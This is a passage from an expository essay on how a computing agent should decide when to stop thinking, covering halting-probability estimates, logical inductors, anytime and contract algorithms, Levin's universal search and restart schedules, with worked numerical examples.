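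V(H) = min { R(H), min over c of [λτ(c, H) + E V(H, c, Y)] }

R(H) is the expected loss from stopping now and taking the best decision available. The other expression is the expected loss from running computation c, seeing its result Y, and then continuing in the best way. The computation uses τ(c, H) units of time or another resource, and λ is the loss assigned to each unit. The agent should stop exactly when no available computation has positive value, counting everything the computation might lead to. Working this out exactly is usually as hard as the original problem, so real programs have to approximate it.

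Tuisov also distinguishes how much information a computation provides from how valuable it is to the agent. Suppose an agent must guess the result of a fair coin toss and whether a machine has a fault that occurs one time in ten. A wrong guess about the coin lowers its utility by 0.01, and a wrong guess about the fault lowers it by 1. Finding out about the coin provides more information, 1 bit compared with 0.47, but raises expected utility by only 0.005, while finding out about the fault raises it by 0.1. An agent that always chose the most informative computation could therefore spend its time on facts that barely affect its utility.

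When the cost per computation varies, the proof that the optimal policy stops also requires that this cost not fall toward zero. Without that condition, the four steps above still limit the expected total cost of thinking, but not the number of computations. The earlier cost formula C(t) = 2 − 1/t violates the condition, though a physical machine can't follow it for long because every computation takes some minimum time and energy.

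The proof makes three other assumptions. Utility must have an upper limit, because otherwise M could be infinite and the bound would rule nothing out. The agent must be free to stop in every state, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that may stop only once it has proved its answer right. Each individual computation must also end.

### Programs that may never halt

The last assumption may seem to beg the question. N counts computations, so an agent that waited for the result of one endless computation would be stuck forever with N equal to 1. The agent can avoid this by running the program one second at a time and treating each second as a separate computation. Each of these computations ends, and its result is either the program's output or the fact that the program is still running. The agent can then choose again.

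This gives a definite limit on how long the agent will wait. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that a program will never halt, and each second of running it costs c. If the program does run forever, the agent will see "still running" every time, and its policy will make it quit after some number of seconds T. With probability p or more it runs for all T seconds, so E[N] is at least pT. But E[N] is also at most (M − m)/c. Therefore

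T ≤ (M − m)/(cp)

Utility lies between 0 and 1, so M − m is at most 1. If each second of thinking carries a penalty of 0.001 and the agent thinks the program has a 50% chance of running forever, it must quit within 2,000 seconds.

This argument uses the agent's own probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose the output is worth 1, each second of running costs 0.001, and the agent is certain that the program has a 1% chance of halting in the next second, however long it has already run. The expected benefit of one more second is then always 0.01, which exceeds the cost, so if the program is endless, the agent will run it forever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent believed the program was sure to halt eventually. If the agent had started with a 1% probability that the program was endless, each second without halting would have raised that probability, and the agent would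 have quit after a little over 11 minutes.

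## How can an agent estimate whether a computation will ever finish?

An agent deciding whether to keep running a program needs a probability that the program will halt soon. If this probability is badly wrong, the agent may run an endless program forever or abandon one that was about to finish. The agent can use Bayes' rule to revise the probability as the program runs, but it still needs a starting value. Choosing one is hard because standard probability theory rules out most of the values an agent would want to use.

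### When to give up on a search

Suppose a machine is searching for a proof and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the search ever finishing. If the search does finish, it does so at a constant rate of 0.01 per unit of time, so it takes 100 units on average. Finding the proof adds 100 to the machine's utility, and each unit of time spent searching subtracts 0.2.

A search that is going to finish is still running at time t with probability e^(−0.01t), while an endless search is certain to be still running. By Bayes' rule, the machine's belief that its search will finish is therefore

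p(t) = 0.5e^(−0.01t) / (0.5e^(−0.01t) + 0.5) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.01t))

The probability that the computation will ever finish falls from 50% at the start to 38% after 50 units, 27% after 100 and 12% after 200, although the only new evidence is that it hasn't finished yet.

Running for one more unit of time adds an expected gain of about p(t) × 0.01 × 100 = p(t) and subtracts 0.2. The machine should therefore stop when p(t) falls to 0.2. At that point e^(0.01t) = 4, so t = ln 4 / 0.01, or about 139 units.

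To find what this plan is worth, we need the chance of success and the average running time:

- The search finishes before the deadline with probability 0.5 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.375, so the expected prize is 37.5.
- An endless search runs for all 139 units. One that would finish runs for 75 on average, counting those that the machine cuts off. The overall average is 107 units, which cost about 21.4.
- The expected net value is about 16.

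The machine also has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 1/4) of abandoning a search that would have succeeded. Searching longer would reduce this risk, but at an expected loss. For example, planning to search for up to 100 units beyond the deadline would add about 7.9 to the expected prize and 11.6 to the expected cost.

For a starting belief p₀, a finishing rate λ, a prize V and a cost c per unit of time, the same steps give the stopping time

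T = (1/λ) × ln[ (p₀ / (1 − p₀)) × (λV − c) / c ]

If the prize is ten times as large, the machine should wait until about 389, less than three times as long. By then its belief that the search will succeed has fallen to 2%, and the chance of giving up on a search that would have succeeded is only 1%. Even for a prize of a million, it should wait only until about 1,082, because the waiting time grows logarithmically with the prize.

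The stopping time also depends on the starting belief, p₀. An agent that is initially 99% sure the computation will finish should wait until about time 598, while one that is less than 20% sure shouldn't start it at all. If p₀ is exactly 1, or waiting carries no penalty, the formula gives no stopping time.

### When the finishing rate changes

The machine could look just one unit ahead in this example because the value of another unit only falls. In other searches, it can rise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a key is in a desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the ten drawers. The first drawer contains it with probability 1/20. After nine empty drawers, the chance that the key is in the desk has fallen to 1/11. Since only one drawer is left, the chance that the next drawer contains the key has risen to 1/11.

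A proof search might also become more productive as it runs, for instance because the machine builds up useful lemmas. Suppose the finishing rate is 0.0001t, which starts at zero and reaches 0.01 at t = 100, and the other numbers stay the same. Taken alone, the next unit of time has negative expected net value until about t = 42, so a machine that looked only one unit ahead would never begin. But a machine that plans to search until about t = 213 has a 45% chance of success and an expected net value of about 11. After that, it should quit, because its falling belief that the search will ever finish outweighs the rising rate.

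The machine has to compare whole plans if the rate rises with time. If the rate falls, the machine should quit sooner than in the original example. Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect, because the longer a search runs, the more likely it is to be a slow one.

### Why the starting belief breaks the rules

The machine's probability of 0.5 is strange because the machine has the full text of its program, which already determines whether the search will finish. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) distinguishes two reasons for being unsure what a computer will output. We may not have seen the input, which could depend on a coin toss, or we may know the input and the program but not have worked out the result. The second is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what we already know but that we have not yet computed.

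Standard probability theory doesn't allow logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the search will finish, a complete record of its run would prove that it finishes, so "the search finishes" follows from basic arithmetic, which has probability 1. The machine would therefore have to assign probability 1 to every search that will finish, before running any of them. It could assign 0.5 only to an endless search that its axioms can't prove to be endless.

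This difficulty is usually called the problem of logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, without new observations. Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) relaxed the law about implication so that it constrains people's beliefs only once they know that A implies B. Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) required beliefs to be consistent only within a limited set of sentences that the agent is considering. Either approach allows a starting probability of 0.5 for the machine, but equally allows 0.05.

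Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no machine can compute the probabilities of an ideal reasoner who knows every theorem. These probabilities must add up correctly and give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1. If a machine could compute them, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and add each sentence or its negation to a list, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything already on the list. The finished list would be consistent, contain all the usual theorems, and settle every question in arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, no machine can produce such a list.

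A machine can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the ideal probabilities in the limit. But Mercier and colleagues note that at any finite stage it has no guarantee that its current guess is close, and it may not even know whether the guess is too high or too low. They write that, for finite beings, narrowly failing to compute the ideal probabilities is as bad as failing by a wide margin.

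A machine that loses utility as it computes, and so will run a search for at most 139 units, only needs to know whether the search will finish within that limit. This is decidable, because the machine can run the search for 139 units, but doing so saves no time. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that no shortcut works in every case. Take any deterministic system that never gives a wrong answer but may say "don't know". For every time limit T, there is a program that doesn't halt within T steps, and a short proof of that fact, but the system will answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. So to save time, a machine has to rely on probabilities even for questions that it could settle by brute force.

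### Beliefs from patterns in the problem

Mathematicians often judge open questions by treating definite facts as if they were random. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, where ln N is about 43. An even number of that size can be written as a sum of two whole numbers in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, and if primes were scattered at random, both numbers would be prime in about one case in 1,800. That gives roughly 10¹⁵ pairs of primes, so the chance of finding none is negligible, and it shrinks as the numbers grow.

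An agent that reasons this way will give the Goldbach program almost no chance of halting. The estimate isn't a proof, because primes aren't random and an exception might exist for a reason the estimate leaves out. But it is a much better basis for a starting belief than treating halting and not halting as equally likely.

### Beliefs from how long programs run

When an agent knows only a program's length, it could base its estimate on how programs of that length usually behave. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, begin with a toy machine that has eight programs, each three bits long. Six of them halt, at steps 1, 1, 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two run forever. A randomly chosen program therefore has a 3/4 chance of halting. If it is still running after step 5, the chance falls to 2/3, then to 3/5 after step 8, 1/2 after step 14, 1/3 after step 15 and zero after step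 16.

On any machine, there is a last step at which some program of a given length halts, and any program of that length still running after that will run forever. But no program can compute this last step for every length, because we could use it to solve the halting problem. Calude and Stay looked for a cutoff that a machine can compute if we accept a small probability of error. They assumed that running times follow some computable probability distribution. They concluded that, for any k, a machine can then compute a time T such that a program still running after T has a probability below 2^(−k) of ever halting. D'Abramo, in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument that also needs some general conditions.

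In their proof, Calude and Stay add up the probability that the assumed distribution gives to all times after T, which is the chance that a program halts after T. The chance that a program still running at T will halt is different, because it also depends on how many programs never halt. Suppose 99% of programs halt, and 1% of those take longer than T. Out of 10,000 programs, 99 halt after T and 100 never halt, so a program still running at T has about a 50% chance of halting, rather than 1%.

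Cristian Calude and Monica Dumitrescu built on this work in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (2018). An anytime algorithm can be interrupted and still give a usable answer, which tends to improve the longer it runs. Theirs runs a program up to a cutoff based on a distribution of halting times. If the program hasn't halted by then, the algorithm answers that it never will, with a bound on the probability of error. Waiting longer makes the bound smaller. An agent deciding whether to continue still has to combine this bound with its own estimate of how many such programs never halt, as the machine in the proof search did with its 0.5.

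Calude and Stay also gave a reason to expect late halting to be rare. If a short program halts at step t, adding a step counter gives a slightly longer program that prints t, so t has a short description. Most large numbers don't have one, because there are far more large numbers than short descriptions. Calude and Stay proved that an N-bit program still running after about 2^(2N) steps can halt only at times that have short descriptions, and that such times make up a vanishing share of all times.

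But a program that halts late must halt at one of those times, so their rarity alone doesn't make halting improbable. The agent must also believe that running times aren't concentrated on them.

The results also depend on which machine runs the programs. Calude and Stay describe a machine on which the one-bit program "1" tests some famous conjecture, while every other program starts with 0 and runs as it would on an ordinary machine. This makes the conjecture's program as short as possible, so its cutoff comes very early, even though nobody has learned anything about the conjecture. One could also design a machine that wastes an enormous number of steps on every operation.

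On a more natural machine, the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long. Its threshold is more than 10^2,000 steps, and Calude and Stay call it hopeless to run a computation that long. The machine in the proof search would have to stop long before the theorem applied.

### A checker that is right about almost every program

Although the halting problem is undecidable, it can be easy to solve in nearly every case. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved this for a common kind of Turing machine in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013). The machine's head reads and writes symbols on a tape that has a left end but no right end, and it starts on the leftmost cell. The program is a table that lists, for each of n internal states and each symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. If the head moves left from the leftmost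 cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a program at random from all those with n states. If n is large, the machine will almost certainly enter a new state at each of its first few steps.
2. Nothing so far has determined which way the head moves in a new state, so it is equally likely to go left or right. The head therefore wanders at random.
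3. A random walk that starts next to an edge will eventually cross it, with probability one.
4. So as n grows, the share of programs whose head falls off before the machine repeats a state approaches 100%.

The checker runs a program for n steps. If the program halts or falls off the tape in that time without repeating a state, the checker can answer whether it finishes. Otherwise it gives no answer, but the share of programs for which this happens approaches zero as n grows.

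The halting problem is easy outside a tiny region that Hamkins and Miasnikov call a "black hole", but any program worth running is likely to be inside it. When the number of states n is large, half of all programs send the head off the tape on the first step, and about 69% do so within five steps. An agent that has been running a proof search for 100 units of time already knows that its program isn't one of these.

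The argument doesn't work if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head can't fall off. For such machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that a simple test settles about 13.5% of programs, those with no instruction that leads to the halt state. Even on a one-way tape, the result depends on convention, since almost all programs halt if falling off the tape counts as halting and almost none do otherwise.

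*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of whole numbers "almost decidable" if a program can settle which numbers belong to it on some decidable set that includes nearly all numbers. We can give any halting problem this property by renumbering the programs so that program m gets the number 2^m and every other number stands for a program that halts immediately. A checker that handles only those other numbers is then right about nearly all numbers, but the original problem is as hard as before. A statement about "most programs" is therefore useful to an agent only if the programs the agent meets resemble a random draw from the same list.

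### Betting on whether programs halt

In a different approach, by Garrabrant and colleagues, the agent learns from experience which kinds of programs halt. Their method works like a prediction market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the agent's probability for the sentence that day. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems, which limit what a trader's shares could be worth. For example, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that once the prover has shown that P and Q can't both be true, one share of each is worth at most $1 in total.

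A "logical inductor" is a sequence of prices that no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can exploit. Exploiting the prices means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces such prices. On each day n, it combines a growing collection of simulated traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader could gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, so its total gains never exceed a dollar.

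They proved three theorems about halting. Each concerns a sequence of programs, one per day, whose code is quick to write down even if the programs take very long to run:

- If every program in the sequence halts, the probability that the market gives to "program n halts" on day n approaches 1.
- If every program provably runs forever, this probability approaches 0.
- If every program runs forever, whether or not anyone can prove it, the probability of "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0, for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

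In the first two cases, the market can reach the right answer long before running the programs or finding the proofs would give it. The third theorem covers the hardest case for Clark's argument, an endless search that no proof can show to be endless. The price of "this search halts" never settles at zero, but the price of "this search halts within a given period" falls toward zero for any period one could specify in advance. To see roughly why, suppose the price of "halts within f(n) steps" kept returning to 10 cents. The prover can check the program's first f(n) steps, so it will eventually refute each such sentence. A trader could therefore sell shares each time and make 10 cents a share again and again, at limited risk.

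This third kind of belief is enough for an agent that loses utility the longer it computes, because the agent can quit once the probability of finishing soon is low enough.

Logical inductors also learn frequencies. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the market's probability for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10%. Similarly, if half of all searches of some kind finish within a million steps, and no efficient rule predicts which, the market's probability that the next one will do so approaches 50%. A machine's starting belief of 0.5 could come from a record like this.

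The method works even on programs designed to defeat it. One such program looks up the market's day-n probability that it will halt, then halts if that probability is below 50% and loops forever otherwise. Any definite prediction would be wrong, as with the program D in Turing's theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, over a sequence of such programs, the market's probability approaches 50%, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 50% it will fall on.

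All these guarantees hold only in the limit, and convergence in the limit is easy to achieve by itself. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and it would eventually be right about every provable sentence. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns ahead of the proofs, but the theorems don't bound how many days it takes to learn any particular pattern. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with random numbers.

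No program can calculate, for every sentence and every threshold below 100%, a day by which the market's probability must exceed that threshold if the sentence is provable. If one could, we could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the market. Either we would find a proof, or the probability would fail to exceed some threshold by the calculated day, which would show that no proof exists. That would decide provability in general, which Turing's theorem rules out.

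Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to think about. A machine that loses 0.2 for each unit of time would also have to count the time spent running the market. It would probably do better with a rough estimate based on how often, and how quickly, similar searches have finished before.

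## How should computing time be divided when running times are unknown?

An agent often has to start computing without a good estimate of how long its computations will take. Computer scientists have developed schedules for this situation. Some keep improving a rough answer until time runs out, and others divide time among several programs, any of which may never end. Many are guaranteed to waste no more than a limited amount of time compared with an agent that knew the running times in advance.

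### Answers that improve with time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced anytime algorithms with the example of a robot that must identify each object on a conveyor belt before the object reaches the end. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot has more time for some than for others. A conventional program that needs five seconds to identify an object returns nothing if stopped after four, whereas an anytime algorithm returns its best guess so far.

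A performance profile describes how good an algorithm's answer is likely to be after each amount of running time. Dean and Boddy used these profiles to divide a robot's thinking time among several objects on a conveyor belt. Suppose object A will leave the belt in 2 seconds and object B in 4. One second of analyzing A adds 6 to the robot's expected utility, and another second adds 4. For B, successive seconds add 8, 3 and 1. A robot that always took the largest gain available would spend its four seconds on B, A, B and B, for a total of 18. Dean and Boddy's method works backward from the last deadline. Only B is still on the belt in the last two seconds, so B gets both and A gets the first two, for a total of 21, the highest possible. If each extra second on an object adds no more than the one before, the method can get as close to optimal as desired by using small enough slices of time.

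Dean and Boddy also considered tasks that yield nothing until a certain time and their full value from then on. A search for a proof is like this, except that the agent doesn't know when the search will succeed, or whether it will.

### When to stop improving an answer

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, treated the decision to stop as a problem in its own right. They start from a time-dependent utility function U(q, t), the utility of having an answer of quality q at time t. The agent could choose a running time in advance and stick to it, or it could check the algorithm's progress and decide each time whether to continue. For the second approach they define

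V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) }

The first expression is the utility of stopping now. The second is the expected utility of running for another interval Δt and then deciding again, where Pr(q′ | q, Δt) is the probability that an answer of quality q improves to q′ in that time. A computer can calculate the best decision for every quality and time in advance by working backward from the latest time allowed.

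Suppose a route planner can run for at most two minutes, and each minute reduces utility by 10. It starts with no route, worth 0, and each minute gives it a 40% chance of finding a rough route worth 50. Another minute then has a 10% chance of improving that to a good route worth 100. This adds only 5 on average, less than the 10 lost by running for another minute, so the planner should stop once it has a rough route but continue if it has found nothing. This rule has an expected net value of 16, compared with 10 for always running one minute and 14 for always running two.

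The probabilities usually come from earlier runs of the algorithm on similar problems. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that collecting them often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion. This is impossible when some of the programs never halt. Their method instead fits a curve to the quality of the answers in the current run and extrapolates it. The agent stops when the curve predicts no higher utility at any later time.

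They tested this on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. With 50 to 90 cities, their method fell short of the best achievable utility by 1.1% to 1.6% on average, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for Hansen and Zilberstein's. A version that looked only one step ahead fell short by 14% to 37%. But the method extrapolates from how the answer has improved so far, so it has nothing to work from in a proof search that has found nothing.

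Dividing computing time becomes more complicated when a system contains several anytime algorithms, the subject of Zilberstein's (1996) survey *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*. A robot that uses one algorithm to interpret a camera image and another to plan a path must divide its time between them, because a better interpretation is of little use if no time remains for planning.

### Programs that must know their deadline

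Some algorithms can trade time for quality only if their time limit is set at the start. For example, a program that plans a route on a grid might use a finer grid when it has more time, but produce no route until it finishes. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, call these contract algorithms, as opposed to interruptible ones.

Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, found a simple way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs it with a time limit of 1, then starts again with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the longest finished run. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends:

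| Current run | Ends at time | Longest run already finished | Elapsed time ÷ finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it. An agent that doesn't know its deadline and is interrupted at any time t after the first run therefore has an answer at least as good as the algorithm would have produced with a limit of t/4.

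If each run is b times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1). Doubling gives the minimum of 4, while increasing each run by half or tripling it gives 4.5. Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no sequence on a single processor does better than 4, and *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve it. More processors lower the best ratio, which Bernstein and colleagues found to be (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m for m processors, or about 2.6 for two and 1.4 for ten.

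A forecast of the deadline also helps. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) describes a schedule with a ratio of 2 if the forecast is right and at most 4 if it is wrong. The agent can achieve this by stretching the doubling schedule so that one run ends exactly at the forecast time. That run then takes up about half of the elapsed time. But if the interruption comes a moment early, the run is unfinished and the ratio rises to nearly 4. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends such schedules to forecasts that arrive one after another, so the agent can adjust its later runs when it learns it has more time than it thought.

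### What to report about an undecidable question

An anytime method can't answer every question in an undecidable class, but it can output what it has established so far. If the Goldbach program is interrupted after checking every even number up to N, it can output that none of them is an exception. That result is true and useful even if the search would never have ended.

The same approach works for questions whose answer is a number. On Calude and Stay's toy machine, six of the eight programs halt. An agent that runs all eight side by side can use the number that have halted so far as a lower bound on the total. This bound is 2 after the first step, 3 after step 8, and 6, the correct total, from step 16 onward. On a machine with longer programs, the bound would also eventually reach the correct total, but the agent would have no general method for determining that the bound had stopped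 rising.

The agent can measure its own progress only with limited precision. Hansen and Zilberstein observe that quality often means closeness to the best possible answer, which the agent doesn't know while it is still computing. It may have to use a bound on the remaining error instead. For undecidable questions, it may not have even that bound. The algorithm of Calude and Dumitrescu partly compensates by providing a bound on the probability of error.

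The value of a partial answer depends on the utility function. An engineer who needs to know that a program won't crash this year can use a guarantee that covers only this year. An agent that values only a final answer to Goldbach's conjecture gains nothing from checking one more even number unless that number is a counterexample.

### Taking turns

An agent with several programs to run, any of which may run forever, should run one step of each in turn. If it instead waited for each program to finish before starting the next, an endless program would block all those after it. Taking turns, an endless program can only slow the others down. With n programs, one that needs t steps will finish within nt steps in total.

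Alternation works even for an infinite list of programs. In round 1 the agent runs one step of program 1. In round 2 it runs one more step of program 1 and the first step of program 2, and in each later round it adds one more program. Program i therefore takes its tth step in round i + t − 1. The rounds up to and including that one contain (i + t − 1)(i + t)/2 steps, so if the third program halts at its tenth step, the agent will know within 78 steps. Every program that halts will eventually do so under this schedule, no matter how many others run forever.

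### Levin's universal search

The order of the list matters a great deal in that scheme, and an arbitrary order may put the useful program very late. In 1973, Leonid Levin found a better way to share the time when the agent can check whether a proposed solution is correct. Solving a jigsaw puzzle is an example, and so is finding a formal proof. Shorter programs get more time, with each extra bit of length halving a program's share. The method can run in phases, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

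1. In phase k, run every program of length ℓ, for each ℓ up to k, for 2^(k−ℓ) steps.
2. Check anything the programs print. If it is a correct solution, stop.
3. Otherwise start phase k + 1, which gives each program twice as long.

The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, so their shares add up to at most the whole and phase k takes at most 2^k steps. Suppose a program of length ℓ would find and check a solution in T steps. The search succeeds no later than the first phase that gives this program at least T steps, and that phase gives it fewer than 2T. So 2^k is less than 2 × 2^ℓ × T for that phase, and all the phases up to and including it take fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ × T steps in total.

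The factor of 4 comes from starting every program afresh in each phase. If the machine can pause programs and resume them, the bound is the one that Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give:

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x)

Here T_U(x) is the time universal search takes on problem x, A is any program that solves x, and ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. The agent doesn't need to know which program A is, or that it exists. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), Levin stated his theorem without saying how to construct the algorithm.

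The constant 2^ℓ(A) doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it can be enormous. It is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, and 100 bits is shorter than most sentences. At a billion steps per second, the search might take 40 trillion years to reach a solution that the 100-bit program would find in one step. Trevisan (2010) asked in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* whether this exponential dependence on program length could be reduced to a polynomial.

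Ray Solomonoff suggested in the 1980s that a machine could reduce the constant by learning. If useful pieces of earlier solutions get short names, new solutions that reuse them have shorter descriptions, and each bit saved halves the search time. Achille and Soatto prove a version of this for systems like language models. The largest possible speed-up is 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. They also show that a system with no penalty for taking time does not need to learn, because it can try every possible solution.

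*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a search that tries programs in order of length and stops each one after a fixed time. The limit prevents endless programs from blocking the search, but the search misses any program that needs more time. Levin's search avoids having to choose such a limit. *Narcissus* (2026) uses a language model's suggestions to decide which programs to try first. On one task, where each search was allowed to try a million programs, a plain search by size never got beyond the smallest ones, while the guided search concentrated on sizes close to those of the suggestions and found the solution. Over 70 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 20% by itself and the older GPT-4o solved 31%, while the guided search solved 47% using only DeepSeek's suggestions.

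When an agent can estimate how long each search would take and what it would yield, it can do better than sharing time by length. Achille and Soatto point to Pandora's problem, in which someone pays to open boxes containing uncertain prizes and may keep only the best one. Suppose opening either of two boxes costs 10. Box A contains 100 with probability 0.5, and box B contains 300 with probability 0.1. A has the higher expected net value, 40 compared with 20, but the best plan is to open B first and stop if it contains the prize. This plan is worth 56 on average, while opening A first is worth at most 55. Opening B first is better because finding 300 there makes opening A unnecessary, while B is still worth opening after finding 100 in A. The agent must give a search that may never end a time limit before it can treat the search as a box.

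### Starting the same program again

Many programs make random choices, and an unlucky choice near the start can keep a run from finishing. Suppose a program halts at step 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise never halts. An agent that runs it once and waits has a 90% chance of waiting forever. If the agent instead restarts the program with new random choices whenever it hasn't halted by step 10, it needs ten runs on average, or 100 steps. The chance that no run has halted after 500 steps is about 0.5%.

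The cutoff has to be right. Restarting after 9 steps would never work, and restarting after 20 would take 190 steps on average. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, give the general formula for a program with random running time X and cutoff t:

f(t) = E[X | X ≤ t] + t × P(X > t) / P(X ≤ t)

The first term is the average length of a successful run, and the second is the average time spent on failed ones. If the agent knows the probabilities of different running times, the best plan is to use the cutoff with the smallest f(t) every time. The agent learns nothing new from a failed run, so it has no reason to change the cutoff.

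*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) cites Kevin Scaman's quick method for estimating the best expected time achievable with restarts. That time is at least 1/E[1/X], where X is the running time without restarts and 1/X counts as zero for a run that never ends. In the example, 1/X is 1/10 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so its average is 1/100 and the lower bound is 100 steps, which the best cutoff achieves. Scaman's upper bound is about 4,100 steps. Both bounds are finite even though the average running time without restarts is infinite.

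### When the right cutoff is unknown

An agent that doesn't know where to cut a run off could double the limit after each failure. This works well for contract algorithms, but here it makes the average total running time infinite. Once the runs are longer than 10 steps, each one still fails with probability 0.9, and each failure doubles the length of the next. Each further attempt therefore adds 1.8 times as much to the average time spent on failed runs as the one before. Increasing the limit by less than 11% at a time would keep the average finite, but the agent would need to know the success probability to choose that figure. Ashur and Har-Peled prove that growing the limits in this way can be arbitrarily slower than the best plan.

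Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman solved the problem in 1993 with the sequence of run lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ... The sequence starts with 1 and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of everything so far, followed by double the largest number. Short runs are more common than long ones, so the agent spends roughly equal total time on each run length. It keeps trying short runs in case they work, without waiting too long to try a longer one.

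In the example, only runs of 16 or more steps can succeed, and the first of these begins after 64 steps. The schedule takes about 663 steps on average, compared with 100 for an agent that knows the right cutoff. In general, if the best plan takes L steps on average, Luby's schedule takes at most a constant times L log L. Luby and colleagues proved that no schedule chosen without knowing the running times can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

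Ashur and Har-Peled found an even simpler method. Before each run, the agent picks a random time limit t with probability proportional to 1/t². This matches Luby's bound with high probability, but not on average, because the average limit is infinite. Its advantage is that many computers can use it at once without coordinating.

Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts*, tested these schedules on programs that plan a robot's path by growing a tree of random moves until it reaches the goal. Restarting made planning three or more times as fast where running times varied widely, and in one case raised the success rate sixfold, but it gave no benefit where running times were stable. Running many copies in parallel did not replace restarting, because if each copy has a 1% chance of finishing quickly, then about half the time none of 64 copies will.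 Amato and colleagues also tried pausing unsuccessful runs and resuming them later, but the overhead of keeping paused programs outweighed the work saved.

Restarting helps only if the next run can go differently. The Goldbach program makes no random choices, so it would check the same numbers in the same order every time. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) studies an intermediate case, where a restart resets the program but the random symbols it reads next may depend on those it has already used. For a given program and limit on this dependence, either some restart rule works for every such source of randomness, with the chance of a long run falling exponentially with its length, or every restart rule has a source that makes it run forever with certainty.

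### When there may be nothing to find

All the guarantees for alternation, universal search and restarts compare the agent with a program that succeeds. *On Optimal Inverters* notes that Levin's method of running all algorithms in parallel works for instances that have a solution, but searches forever if there is none. The schedules are also designed to save time, without accounting for whether the result is worth the time it takes.

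An agent can also decide when to give up by applying a stopping rule to the whole schedule. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the randomized program is as described, with a 0.1 chance of halting at step 10 on each run, and a 50% chance that it never halts on any run. Success adds 500 to the agent's utility and each step subtracts 1. After n failed runs, the probability that the program can halt is 0.9ⁿ/(1 + 0.9ⁿ). One more run adds 50 times this probability to expected utility and subtracts 10, so it is worthwhile only while the probability is above 0.2. The agent therefore gives up after 14 failed runs, or 140 steps. Before the first run, the chance that it will abandon a program that would have halted on a later run is 11%.

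## Does deciding how long to think lead to an infinite regress?

An agent has to do some arithmetic to work out that it should give up on a program after 14 failed runs, and that arithmetic takes time. It could first calculate whether the arithmetic is worth doing, but then it could also ask whether that calculation is worth doing, and so on. If the agent had to justify every calculation with an earlier one, it would never start.

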